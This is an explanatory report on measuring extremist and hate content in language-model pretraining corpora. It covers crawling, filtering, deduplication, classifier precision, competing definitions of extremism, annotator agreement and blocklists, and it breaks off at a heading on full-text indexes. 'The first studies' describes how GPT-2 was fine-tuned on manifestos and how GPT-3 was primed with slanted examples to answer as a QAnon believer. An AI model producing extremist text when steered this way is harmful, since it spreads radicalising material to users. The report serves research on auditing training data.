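# Measuring extremist and radical-ideology content in language-model pretraining corpora

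## Training text and why its extremist share is measured

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The largest open corpora hold more than ten trillion tokens, most of them from web pages that nobody has reviewed for use in training. Some of those pages contain extremist text, which promotes an extremist ideology rather than reporting on it or arguing against it. Others contain hate speech, which expresses hatred of a group and may have no ideology behind it. Auditors of training data try to measure how much of each a corpus contains. They then have to ask whether that amount matters for the model and whether the builders of the corpus should remove it.

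### How a web page becomes training text

Training text usually comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit whose archive of web pages goes back to 2008. More than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from this archive, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). The archive exceeds 9.5 petabytes, but it covers only part of the web and is not a representative sample. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, English pages dominate, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, block it. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Anyone who builds a training corpus from the archive must therefore decide whether to remove it.

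After a crawl, text extraction removes the HTML from each page and keeps the prose. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it contained too many menus and too much boilerplate. They used a different program to extract text from the raw HTML, and the models they trained on that text scored higher. Each extracted page becomes a document, which Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, define as the text from a single URL. A document may be a news article or a whole forum thread, and removing a thread's HTML can also remove the boundaries between different authors' posts.

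Next come the filters. A classifier is any program, from a word list to a large language model, that assigns a label or a score to a text. A filter is a rule that removes documents or passages, often those whose score crosses a threshold. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, give the share of web text that each step of their pipeline caught:

| Step | What goes | Share |
|---|---|---|
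| Language | Pages with an English score below 0.5 | 61.7% of bytes |
| Common paragraphs | Headers, navigation and other repeats | about 70% of paragraphs |
| Repeated URLs | Later crawls of the same address | 53.2% of documents |
| Identical documents | The same text at several addresses | 14.9% of the documents left |
| Quality, first rule set | Text that fails the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model | 15.2% of characters |
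| Quality, second rule | Paragraphs that do not end in punctuation | 22.7% of characters |
| Content | Sentences that score as hateful or sexual | 5.5–7.3% of text |
| Repeated paragraphs | Remaining boilerplate, such as bylines | 18.7% of paragraphs |

The rows use different units, so they do not add up to a total, but the first two alone shrank 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

The content row matters most for extremist text. Soldaini and colleagues trained two small classifiers on a public set of labelled online comments, one for hate and one for sexual material, and deleted every sentence that scored above 0.4. A cut-off of 0.0004 generally produced models that did better on benchmark tasks, but it removed 29.1–34.9% of the text, which would have left them short of tokens, so they kept the looser setting. Because the filter deletes only individual sentences, a racist essay's argument can remain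 after its slurs are removed. The quality rules add little protection, since a well-punctuated manifesto passes a punctuation test. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the word "quality" for such rules and call their selection criteria "inherently ideological".

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact methods compare URLs, whole documents or paragraphs. Penedo and colleagues use a fuzzy method, MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words (5-grams) and uses them to compute 112 numerical fingerprints, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates when all eight fingerprints in at least one group match. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, where *s* is the number of 5-grams the two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. The chance is about 77% at *s* = 0.75 and 5% at *s* = 0.5.

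They ran this procedure on each Common Crawl snapshot separately, because deduplicating across all the snapshots at once did little to improve their models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in the corpus dozens of times. An auditor counting copies of a manifesto will find fewer in a corpus that was deduplicated across snapshots, even if both corpora were built from the same crawls.

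The last step is mixing, in which builders combine the web text with code, research papers, books and encyclopedias. They may repeat a source they value, so the model is trained on it more often.

### Open corpora and closed ones

Four public corpora show the range of material that can be audited. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the oldest, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). It comes from a single April 2019 snapshot, and Dodge and colleagues count 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in it. Its builders discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms, which removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The rule also disproportionately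 removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people.

Dolma, the corpus the Allen Institute for AI uses to train its OLMo models, contains three trillion tokens of English in about 4.4 billion documents. Hugging Face's FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots when it was released in 2024, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that it now has more than 18.5 trillion. FineWeb's published recipe includes a blocklist for adult websites but no filter for hate speech.

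CulturaX contains 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, and more than half of the dataset is not in English. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) merged two older multilingual collections and removed pages on a blacklist of 3.7 million web addresses. They then removed outliers in each language using a dozen measures, including the share of flagged words. They set each threshold at the 10th or 90th percentile for that language, so the share of flagged words a page may contain depends on the other pages in its language.

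Auditors study open corpora because they can rarely get access to closed ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually, lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Soldaini and colleagues observe that the makers of proprietary models often withhold even the size of the corpus. Auditors therefore use open corpora to draw inferences about closed ones. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have ingested the documents in Dolma, since most of those documents come from Common Crawl and C4. This inference is reasonable for individual documents, but it is a poor guide to the share of extremist content in a closed corpus, because several of the largest companies run their own crawlers and outsiders do not know what their filters remove.

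Even an open corpus can be too large to read. Soldaini and colleagues concede that nobody can inspect all of Dolma. At this scale, auditors can only search the text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss family of models.

### The terms of measurement

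Prevalence is the share of a corpus that belongs to a class, such as extremist text. An auditor can measure it by documents or by tokens. Reddit posts make up 8.6% of Dolma's documents but only 2.9% of its tokens, because they are short. If extremist text is concentrated in short posts, it will also make up a larger share of documents than of tokens.

Three further terms describe how well a classifier performs. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of documents in the class that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of documents outside the class that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are in the class.

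Suppose a sample of 200,000 documents contains 100 extremist ones, a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, which is roughly what Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma. A classifier with 80% recall flags 80 of the 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 199,900, which adds 1,999 false alarms. Because extremist documents are so rare, the false alarms far outnumber the correct detections, and precision is only 80 out of 2,079, or less than 4%. The classifier flags 1.04% of the sample, about twenty times the true share, even though it classifies about 99% of documents correctly.

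### Reasons for measuring

One worry is that a model will memorise extremist text. Researchers have extracted names and contact details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues point to evidence that a model can memorise a text from a single example. They therefore report how often a term occurs instead of its share of the corpus. A thousand copies of a manifesto are a negligible fraction of 15 trillion tokens, but the model still trains on the manifesto a thousand times. Nikolaev and Mattheis fear that a model that repeats such material without commentary will expose users to it and, over time, make it seem normal.

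A model may also absorb a slant from its training text without repeating any of it. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked which had some good or bad trait. The model leaned towards "Jewish" and against "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera, so it depends on which sites a corpus includes. The match between corpus and model is a correlation, and showing that the text caused the bias would require training a second model without that text.

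The third reason is that a model trained on too little extremist text may be bad at recognising it. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that models already struggle to identify fringe political positions because examples are scarce. Filters designed for other purposes can make them scarcer. Penedo and colleagues made an educational subset of FineWeb and compared a model trained on it with one trained on the full corpus. The full-corpus model generally had lower perplexity on posts from Gab, 4chan and the misogynist "manosphere", meaning that it predicted them better. Only the later experiments on removal directly test whether a model can recognise or rebut such posts, which is a different skill from predicting them.

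### The first studies

Concern about extremist knowledge in language models began with their output. In 2019 the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on the manifestos of white-supremacist mass shooters. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and the model could then write only like a manifesto. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) found that GPT-3 needed no extra training. It answered plain questions about the Wagner Group, the QAnon conspiracy theory and the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division mostly accurately and in a neutral tone. When three slanted question-and-answer pairs preceded the QAnon questions, it answered as a believer would. Given part of a thread from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017, it wrote more in the same style.

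McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, to avoid picking the most alarming ones. But OpenAI had not released the training corpus, and output alone is weak evidence of what a corpus contains. A model may describe Atomwaffen neutrally because it was trained on newspaper coverage, and it may continue an Iron March thread either because the forum was in its training data or because it is copying the sample in its prompt.

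In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined the text in a random 1% of the files from Common Crawl's November and December 2020 release, which held 2.6 billion pages. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages, roughly 115 gigabytes. They ran three hate-speech detectors on these pages: DELIMIT, a neural network trained on data from Twitter and Reddit; HateSonar, a simpler statistical model; and a list of hateful n-grams (runs of one or more words), which flagged a page if it had at least three matches. They used a second n-gram list to detect sexual text.

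They also tested a popular quality filter, which scores each page by its perplexity under a model of Wikipedia text. They sorted the pages into three equal groups by this score and compared the best third with the worst:

| Detector | All pages | "High quality" third | "Low quality" third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| 1 or more hate n-grams | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.19% |
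| 3 or more hate n-grams | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| 10 or more hate n-grams | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.70% |
| 10 or more sexual n-grams | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |

The quality score removes most of the heavily sexual pages but few of the hateful ones. This is the study's most reliable result because it compares each detector's results only with that same detector's results.

The figures of 4 to 6% are much less reliable. The three detectors roughly agree on the total but flag different pages. The word list caught slurs, HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages but did not measure precision, and a detector with 95% specificity would flag 5% of a corpus that contained no hate speech. They also did not look specifically for extremist text, which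 may contain no slurs.

An audit that avoids these problems has six tasks. The auditor has to define the class of text and then search the corpus for it by website, keyword or known passage. Because a search misses whatever its author did not think of, the auditor also has to run a classifier on a wider sample. The auditor uses the classifier's flags to estimate prevalence, correcting for its errors. The builders of the corpus can then decide whether to remove the text, label it, rewrite it or leave it in. To test a decision to change the corpus, someone has to train models with and without the change and compare their behavior.

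## Deciding what counts as extremist text

Before counting extremist documents, an auditor needs a written test that different readers can apply to the same page with the same result. In *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing*, Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2021) found no consensus among scholars on what extremism means or how it differs from radicalisation. Some researchers use the two words as synonyms. Others reserve "radicalisation" for the psychological process that comes before extremism or terrorism. In a historical reading, the two are completely separate, because radicals oppose the established order, sometimes peacefully and democratically, while extremists oppose democracy itself. In their audit of Dolma, Nikolaev and Mattheis gave their models three definitions in turn and compared the results.

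### Three definitions

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* describes extremism as "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The aim must be to "negate or destroy the fundamental rights and freedoms of others", to "undermine, overturn or replace" the country's liberal parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create "a permissive environment" for others to do either. Hatred without such an aim does not meet the definition, and neither does a lawful campaign to change the constitution. The government also limits "intolerance" to an actively repressive approach, so strong dislike of a group is not enough.

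Nikolaev and Mattheis date this definition to 2014, probably by a slip, but the government published it on 14 March 2024. Their prompt follows the 2024 text almost word for word. The definition in force in 2014 came from the government's 2011 Prevent strategy. The law firm Withers, in *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024), quotes the government's 2015 version of it, which defines extremism as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values", including democracy, the rule of law and tolerance of different faiths. On its face, that version covers more speech than the 2024 definition, because a writer can oppose a value without wanting to destroy anyone's rights.

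J. M. Berger, a researcher of extremist movements, defines extremism as the belief that an in-group can "never" succeed, or even survive, without hostile action against an out-group. The in-group shares an identity such as a religion, race or nation, and the out-group is whoever does not belong. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks through discrimination to genocide, and it must be part of what the in-group means by success. Because of the word "never", the definition excludes the beliefs of people who fight an invader and would stop when the invader left. Berger adds that most broad identities, such as Christian or Muslim, are not extremist in themselves. Nikolaev and Mattheis changed "an in-group" to the author's in-group so that a model classifies a text by its author's beliefs and ignores beliefs the author merely describes.

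The third definition, adapted from a 2013 handbook by the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid, is a list of traits. Under this definition, extremism is political expression "not acceptable to the more moderate mainstream of political life", usually on the far left or far right. Extremist groups tend to be anti-constitutional, antidemocratic, antipluralistic, fanatical, intolerant, uncompromising, single-minded and authoritarian. They believe that the ends justify the means, including political violence. They prefer "violence over persuasion, uniformity over diversity, unity over pluralism and orders over dialogue".

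A list like this gives a reader concrete traits to look for, but Schmid's wording does not specify how many are enough. The traits also describe groups and parties, and a single web page may show only one or two. Because the mainstream shifts, a view can stop being extremist when enough people adopt it.

The choice of definition affects what kind of text an auditor finds as well as how much. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read thirty texts a model had flagged, ten for each definition. Four of the ten flagged under Berger's definition were hate speech with no extremist narrative, compared with two under Schmid's and none under the UK government's. Samples of ten are too small to estimate rates, but the pattern fits the wording of the definitions, since Berger counts verbal attacks as hostile action and the UK government requires a political aim.

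Mattheis also applied her own test, calling a text extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted an extremist actor or author, or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. When she rejected a text the model had flagged, the model may have misapplied its definition, or it may have applied the definition correctly but her test gave a different result.

### Lists of banned groups

An auditor can avoid defining extremism by using an official list of banned organisations and counting the text that they produce or that promotes them. Anyone can check such a count against the list, but it will miss a great deal. The UK government acknowledges that most extremist material is legal and that some of the neo-Nazi and Islamist groups active in Britain are not banned. Michael Gove, the minister responsible, told Parliament that banning a group requires a "much higher threshold" than calling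 it extremist, according to The National's *What is the UK government's new definition of extremism* (2024). A group that ministers call extremist loses government funding and contact with officials, but JURIST's *UK government releases new definition of ‘extremism’* (2024) notes that its members do not become criminals, unlike members of a terrorist group.

Lists also lean towards one ideology. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that international and corporate lists largely cover jihadist groups, and they suspect that platforms have removed jihadist text to comply with these lists. Of the thirty texts, nine contained right-wing extremist narratives and none contained jihadist ones. The gap may equally reflect which websites happened to be in Dolma. Either way, an auditor who searched Dolma only for banned groups would risk searching for text that platforms had already deleted and missing most of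 the extremist text that remained.

### Safe, Topical and Toxic

All three definitions sort documents into extremist and not extremist, so a history of fascism falls in the same class as a page unrelated to extremism. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates these two kinds of page. It labels a web page Safe if the page has nothing to do with a given harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or critically, and Toxic if it promotes the harm. The labels apply to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For example, a history of riots is Topical for hate and violence, while a page that endorses terrorism is Toxic. Someone building a corpus can then remove the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones.

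"Ideological harm" only partly overlaps with extremism. Its Toxic class contains health disinformation, political radicalisation and pseudoscience. Mendu and colleagues' example of a Toxic page in this category is a Reddit thread whose title insults conservatives. None of the three definitions would cover that thread, or a page that sells a false cancer cure. Two central kinds of extremist text, the promotion of racial hatred and the endorsement of terrorism, are classed under hate and violence instead. The published prevalence figures cover ideological harm as a whole, and misinformation and biased narratives make up 46% of its Toxic pages, so the figures don't show how much text is extremist.

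Two in-house experts tested the scheme by independently labelling 491 pages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good for a subjective task, but the figure covers all five harms together, and pornography is easier to recognise than radicalisation. Mendu and colleagues found that the hardest pages to label were reports in which a journalist relays one person's hateful statement about another without defending it.

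### Graded labels and their annotators

A third approach replaces yes and no with degrees. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, published Counter, a dataset of about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan. Most of the posts are jihadist or far-right. Each has a radicalisation level:

| Level | Content of the post |
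|---|---|
| Negative | Neutral or tolerant, with no extremist views |
| Expression of radical views | Shares or approves an extremist view without urging anyone to act |
| Using radical propaganda | Passes on slogans, videos, conspiracy theories or disinformation |
| Associated with radical groups | Claims membership of a group or admires it |
| Dehumanizing the other | Degrades people for their ethnicity, religion or nationality |
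| Call for action against others | Calls for violence or endorses it |

Riabi and colleagues define radical content as opposition to a political, social or religious system, which is broader than any of the three definitions of extremism. The levels also measure several things at once. One post can repeat a slogan, praise a group and degrade a minority, and the annotator must decide which level to assign.

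A second label, "call for action", has five steps from negative to very high. Riabi and colleagues describe it as the degree to which a post motivates people to act. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same labels and has Riabi as a co-author, describes it as the degree to which a post needs intervention, up to urgent action. The two definitions could give the same post different scores, since a moderator might urgently want to remove a post that does not call on anyone to act.

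A contractor labelled the whole dataset under fixed guidelines. Two trained linguists then relabelled 2,624 of the French posts and 921 of the English ones, under looser instructions that left room for their judgement. Agreement among the three on Fleiss's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.50 for radicalisation levels and 0.43 for calls for action in French, but only 0.26 and 0.13 in English. The linguists also differed from each other on French calls for action, where one agreed with the contractor far more (0.63) than the other did (0.35).

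Riabi and colleagues suggest several reasons: coded messages, differences in culture and background, and different thresholds for calling a text dangerous. Language probably contributed too. Both linguists were native French speakers fluent in English, and they found the English posts much cruder and more violent in tone. When the same linguists labelled English posts generated by a language model, their agreement on the radicalisation level was 0.51, compared with 0.33 on real posts. The generated posts sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords, which may have made them easier to label, but the linguists also had more practice by then.

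Riabi and colleagues encouraged their annotators to be subjective, so annotators with a strict rulebook would probably agree more than these did. Still, the disagreement carries over into any classifier trained on the labels. A classifier trained on the contractor's labels for calls for action in French text scored 66 out of 100 against the contractor's own labels and 53 against the majority vote of all three annotators.

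### Five test cases

The differences show up most clearly in single documents. Applied to five invented ones, the published wording gives these labels, several of which another reader could contest:

| Document | UK | Berger | Schmid | Mendu and colleagues | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report of an attack | No | No | No | Topical | Negative |
| Scholar quoting a manifesto | No | No | No | Topical | Negative |
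| Polite essay for ethnic separation | Yes, if by force | Yes, if survival depends on it | Unclear | Probably Toxic | Radical views |
| Slur-filled game chat | No | No | No | Toxic | Dehumanizing |
| Calm argument that a cause justifies killing | Depends on the cause | Depends on the target | Yes, on one trait | Toxic | Call for action |

Every test gives the same answer for a news report about extremists, but models still get such pages wrong, as with four of the thirty texts that Mattheis read, which were news articles about extremists or terrorists. Labelling the author's stance, and treating quoted or reported words as someone else's, settles the case. A list of banned groups would not help, because a report on an attack names the group that carried it out.

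The same rule works for a scholar's article until quotation takes up most of it. Most visitors to a page with two lines of comment above a complete manifesto will use it as a copy of the manifesto. The UK government counts giving extremists an "uncritical platform" as extremist behaviour, and an auditor can adapt this by exempting a page only if its author comments critically on what it reproduces. An auditor who studies memorisation would mark the quoted passage regardless of the commentary, because the model trains on the same words either way.

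A separatist essay, even if it is polite, meets the UK definition if separation would take away other people's right to live equally under the law. It meets Berger's definition if the author claims that one people cannot survive without keeping another apart, since Berger counts discrimination as hostile action. Of the traits on Schmid's list, the essay shows antipluralism and a preference for uniformity over diversity, but not fanaticism or violence. A workable rule is to count an essay as extremist if its proposal would deprive people of rights because of their ethnicity. This would include an essay in favour of forced removal but not one in favour of voluntary cultural associations.

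Players who trade racial slurs in a game chat express hatred without proposing anything. The publisher's description of Berger's book, on the website Books from Scotland, distinguishes extremism from "run-of-the-mill hatred and racism", and the chat belongs with the latter. If extremist text must make an ideological claim, the chat is hate speech instead. Counter's scale puts the chat on the fifth level and the separatist essay on the second. This is awkward because anyone who removed posts from the fifth level upwards would delete the chat and keep the essay.

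The three definitions of extremism give different results for texts that argue for killing. Schmid's covers any argument that the end justifies lethal means. The UK definition depends on the cause. It covers an essay that justifies killing members of Parliament to stop them doing their jobs, but may not cover one that defends assassinating a foreign dictator, because the writer does not want to destroy anyone's rights or a democracy. Berger's requires a permanent need for hostility toward an out-group, so it excludes an argument that one particular killing is necessary. An auditor could instead count any endorsement of unlawful killing for a political, religious or social cause, but would then need written exceptions for just war philosophy and histories of resistance to tyranny.

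### Borderline, religious and historical texts

Some writers keep moderators' rules in mind and produce borderline text that makes extreme ideas look normal while avoiding slurs, threats and open calls for violence. Mattheis gave one of the thirty texts its own code, "mainstreaming", for this reason. She classed four more as highly partisan or violent texts that contained no extremist narrative but still seemed to her unsuitable for training. Nikolaev and Mattheis worry that a model trained on such material could produce extremist text even if a filter had removed every openly extremist document.

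Borderline text seems to fit the third aim in the UK definition, creating a permissive environment, but the government requires that the author do so intentionally, and a document seldom shows intention. In the sample, the mainstreaming text was identified using Berger's definition. Auditors can give borderline text its own label and report the count with and without it, so they don't have to decide whether it is extremist.

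Religious text is also hard to classify, because many scriptures contain commands to make war on other peoples. A model given one chapter alone could detect an in-group, an out-group and a need for hostile action. Schmid's list names people of a "religious-fundamentalist orientation" among those who favour violence. Torregrosa and colleagues disagree, arguing that fundamentalists, such as the Amish, follow the fixed practices of the past literally but need not be violent or antidemocratic. But they do count a theological narrative as extremist when its author uses religion to justify action over a political grievance. That suggests a usable rule of excluding scripture and ordinary commentary from the extremist class and including any text that uses a verse to justify attacking living people.

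With historical text, the date of the web page carrying it matters more than the date it was written. Berger's case studies include the Roman destruction of Carthage and *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic conspiracy tract, according to his distributor Penguin Random House. His definition works in any century because it depends only on what one group believes about another. Schmid's presupposes a democratic society with a moderate mainstream, so it is little help in classifying a tract from an empire where persecution was normal policy. A hate site may promote the *Protocols* as a revelation, while an archive may publish the same text with a historian's introduction and without promoting it.

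### Posts without their threads

An annotator needs to know where a text came from to tell a hate site from an archive. The UK government's definition also depends on this kind of context. Officials must look first for intention and then for a pattern, typically three or more instances of extreme behaviour within six months. Nikolaev and Mattheis had their models apply the wording of the UK definition without this method, instructing them to use only the content of each document and ignore its source and author. There may be no alternative when auditing billions of documents, because a corpus is made up of separate pages and most authors are anonymous.

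Mattheis could not classify four of the thirty texts because she could not tell what their local references meant. They appeared to be political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world. Three of the four came from the sample for Schmid's definition, which is therefore either the best for finding extremism outside the West or the most likely to lead to mislabeling heated local politics as extremism. She also thought one xenophobic text might count as extremist in its original setting.

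When the extraction program strips out the boundaries between forum posts, a user who promotes an extremist view and another who rebuts it look like one incoherent author. A single post can also be too short or too coded to judge. On incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of relationships, de Kock and colleagues found ordinary advice about exercise that contained no hatred but was written in the private vocabulary that identifies the group. Other posts use coded terms for suicide and mass murder that outsiders read as harmless.

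Splitting a long text into pieces causes a similar problem. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the neo-Nazi writer James Mason gives far more space to the failings of white people and fellow neo-Nazis than to any out-group. A page from his book could therefore fail Berger's test because it mentions no out-group. An annotator can often recover the context if the web address survives. Otherwise, "unknown context" is a more accurate label than yes or no, provided that the auditor reports how many documents received it.

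### The objection that every definition is political

When the UK government published its new definition of extremism, the Archbishops of Canterbury and York warned that it could "vilify the wrong people", according to the Inverness Courier's *What is the Government's new definition of extremism*. Lowe argues in *New UK Definition of Extremism* that its terms appear to cover groups that people would not normally associate with extremism, although the government calls it narrower than the old one. A minister decides which groups it covers, and that decision is final.

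Academic definitions are just as open to dispute once someone applies them. In The MIT Press Reader's *Anatomy of Extremism*, Berger uses his definition to analyse the conduct of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, in Minnesota. The agency's supporters would presumably reject the comparison. The objection to filtering training data with such a definition is that whoever writes it decides which political views the model is trained on.

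No neutral definition exists, as the objection says, but a builder who doesn't write one down still has to filter. Using a list of obscene words is also a decision about which text to exclude, made without any argument for it. Nikolaev and Mattheis state three definitions and compare what each catches, so a reader can see which documents' classification depends on the definition chosen. *Redefining Extremism* (2024), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argues that a working definition should fit the setting in which people use it and change when that setting does. The UK government wrote its definition to decide whom ministers should meet and fund, so an auditor of training text, who has a different purpose, can reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

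Comparing the definitions has limits. All three come from European and American work on extremism, so a document that meets all of them has not passed three independent tests. A model may also fail to apply the definition in its prompt. In the audit, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 flagged much the same documents whether it received the definitions singly or together, but a second model rejected most of those documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that Qwen had firm criteria of its own, which did not quite match any definition they had supplied. They print the thirty texts in full, so readers can assign their own labels.

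## Searching a corpus by website and keyword

Once auditors have a definition, they need to find documents to apply it to. The easiest method is to look up websites already known for extremist text, which requires no classifier and very little reading. Auditors can also search the text for words and phrases, which takes more computing but finds pages on sites that nobody has listed.

### Counting documents by website

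Many corpora store a web address with each document, and a short program can extract the domain from it. The auditor has to decide how much of the address to keep. The mobile and desktop versions of a site should be counted together, even though they often have separate domains, but two blogs on the same hosting service should be counted separately.

The auditor then compares the domains with a list of extremist sites and counts the matches. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which analysed several large corpora, counts both the documents and the tokens from each domain. Finally, someone reads a random sample of the matching pages, because some pages on a listed site may not be extremist.

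### The Washington Post's analysis of C4

The best-known audit is the Washington Post's analysis of C4, from April 2023. Two years earlier, Dodge and colleagues had ranked the corpus's 25 largest websites by tokens and found patents, Wikipedia and newspapers. The Post's journalists wanted to examine more of the ranking. Two of them, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. The Allen Institute for AI first gave them the 1,000 largest domains, but these held only 8% of the tokens, so the journalists obtained all 15.7 million domains. They merged the mobile and language versions of each site and ranked the sites by tokens. They then used data from the analytics firm Similarweb to sort about 10 million sites by subject. They could not categorise the rest, often because the sites had gone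 offline.

The Guardian's *Fresh concerns raised over sources of training material for AI systems* (2023) highlights three political sites from the results. RT, a Russian state-backed propaganda outlet, was among the 100 largest sources in C4. The white nationalist site VDARE was among the 1,000 largest, and the far-right news site Breitbart was also in the corpus.

The top 1,000 sites average about 12 million tokens each, so VDARE probably supplied millions. The ranking also includes much smaller sites, such as the programmer Simon Willison's blog, which is in 106,649th place with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total (Willison, 2023).

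These VDARE pages had all passed C4's obscene-word filter. The ranking measures only how much text each site supplied, so RT's total includes sports reports as well as propaganda. The Post did not estimate how many pages on any site promoted an ideology.

### The domain check in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis worked from documents to websites. They took the sixteen documents that Mattheis had judged extremist or hateful and counted how many of their 200,000 sampled Dolma documents came from the same domain as each. No two of the sixteen shared a domain. Most of the openly extremist sites, including two white nationalist blogs, supplied one document each. Most of the sites that supplied more were ones few people would list as extremist, such as an Israeli news and security site (four documents), a traditionalist Catholic media platform (three) and a parody encyclopedia (two).

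They also checked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for coordinated harassment, because they already knew it was in Dolma. They found five documents from the forum but do not report whether any were extremist.

These counts are small because the sample is small. Nikolaev and Mattheis put Dolma at roughly 5 billion documents, excluding code, so the sample contains about one document in 25,000. Five documents from Kiwi Farms correspond to about 125,000 in the whole corpus, but with such a small count, the true number could easily be anywhere from 40,000 to 290,000. A blog with 1,000 pages in Dolma has a 4% chance of appearing in the sample, so the corpus probably contains many times more small extremist blogs than the sample does.

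One flagged domain, which supplied two documents, was an investigative archive of chats leaked from extremist communities on the messaging platform Discord. The archive exists to expose these communities, but the chats are in the members' own words, and a model may train on them without any explanation of why the archive published them. An auditor would therefore include the archive when looking for pages that contain extremist writing, but not when looking for sites that promote extremism.

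### What blocklists remove

A blocklist filter discards every page from the sites on a list. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that domain counts have limited value for screening out harmful documents, but that the Kiwi Farms result suggests some filtering by domain was warranted. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a single entry for Kiwi Farms might remove 100,000 documents, while the small blogs would each have to be found and listed separately.

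Most of the lists that builders use were made for other purposes. Many builders rely on UT1, a collection of themed lists that schools use to restrict internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs both add sites to it, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that, of the roughly 4.6 million entries its team used to build RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, 4,516,478 were adult sites and only 390 came under "hate, racism, etc". A builder can therefore report using a blocklist of millions of sites while blocking almost no extremist ones.

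The RefinedWeb team also found that the list blocked harmless sites. They ran it on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They then inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant portion of the pages it removed. Checking the entries with the most matches takes little work and finds the mistakes that remove the most pages, but it will not find a small site that the list blocks wrongly.

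Filtering by website can also mishandle blogs on hosting services. Several of the blogs in the Dolma check were on Blogspot or WordPress, which host a vast number of unrelated blogs. A blocklist entry with a blog's full address removes only that blog. But *FLUX* (2026), a recipe for building a web corpus, looks up only a page's registered domain, which for a hosted blog may be the hosting company's domain. In that case, the filter either misses the blog or, if the company's domain is on the list, removes every blog the company hosts.

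FLUX also uses UT1. On 10,000 files from a 2025 crawl, the list removed 12,057 documents containing 0.26% of the tokens. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-language model, gives adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news as examples of what the model's builders block with UT1, but does not mention hate.

It is hard to know how many other builders use such lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and listed Falcon as the only model with a website blocklist. For ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, they found no mention of any strategy for filtering harmful text. The survey probably undercounts blocklists, since the builders of FineWeb and CulturaX also use them.

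### How a full-text index works

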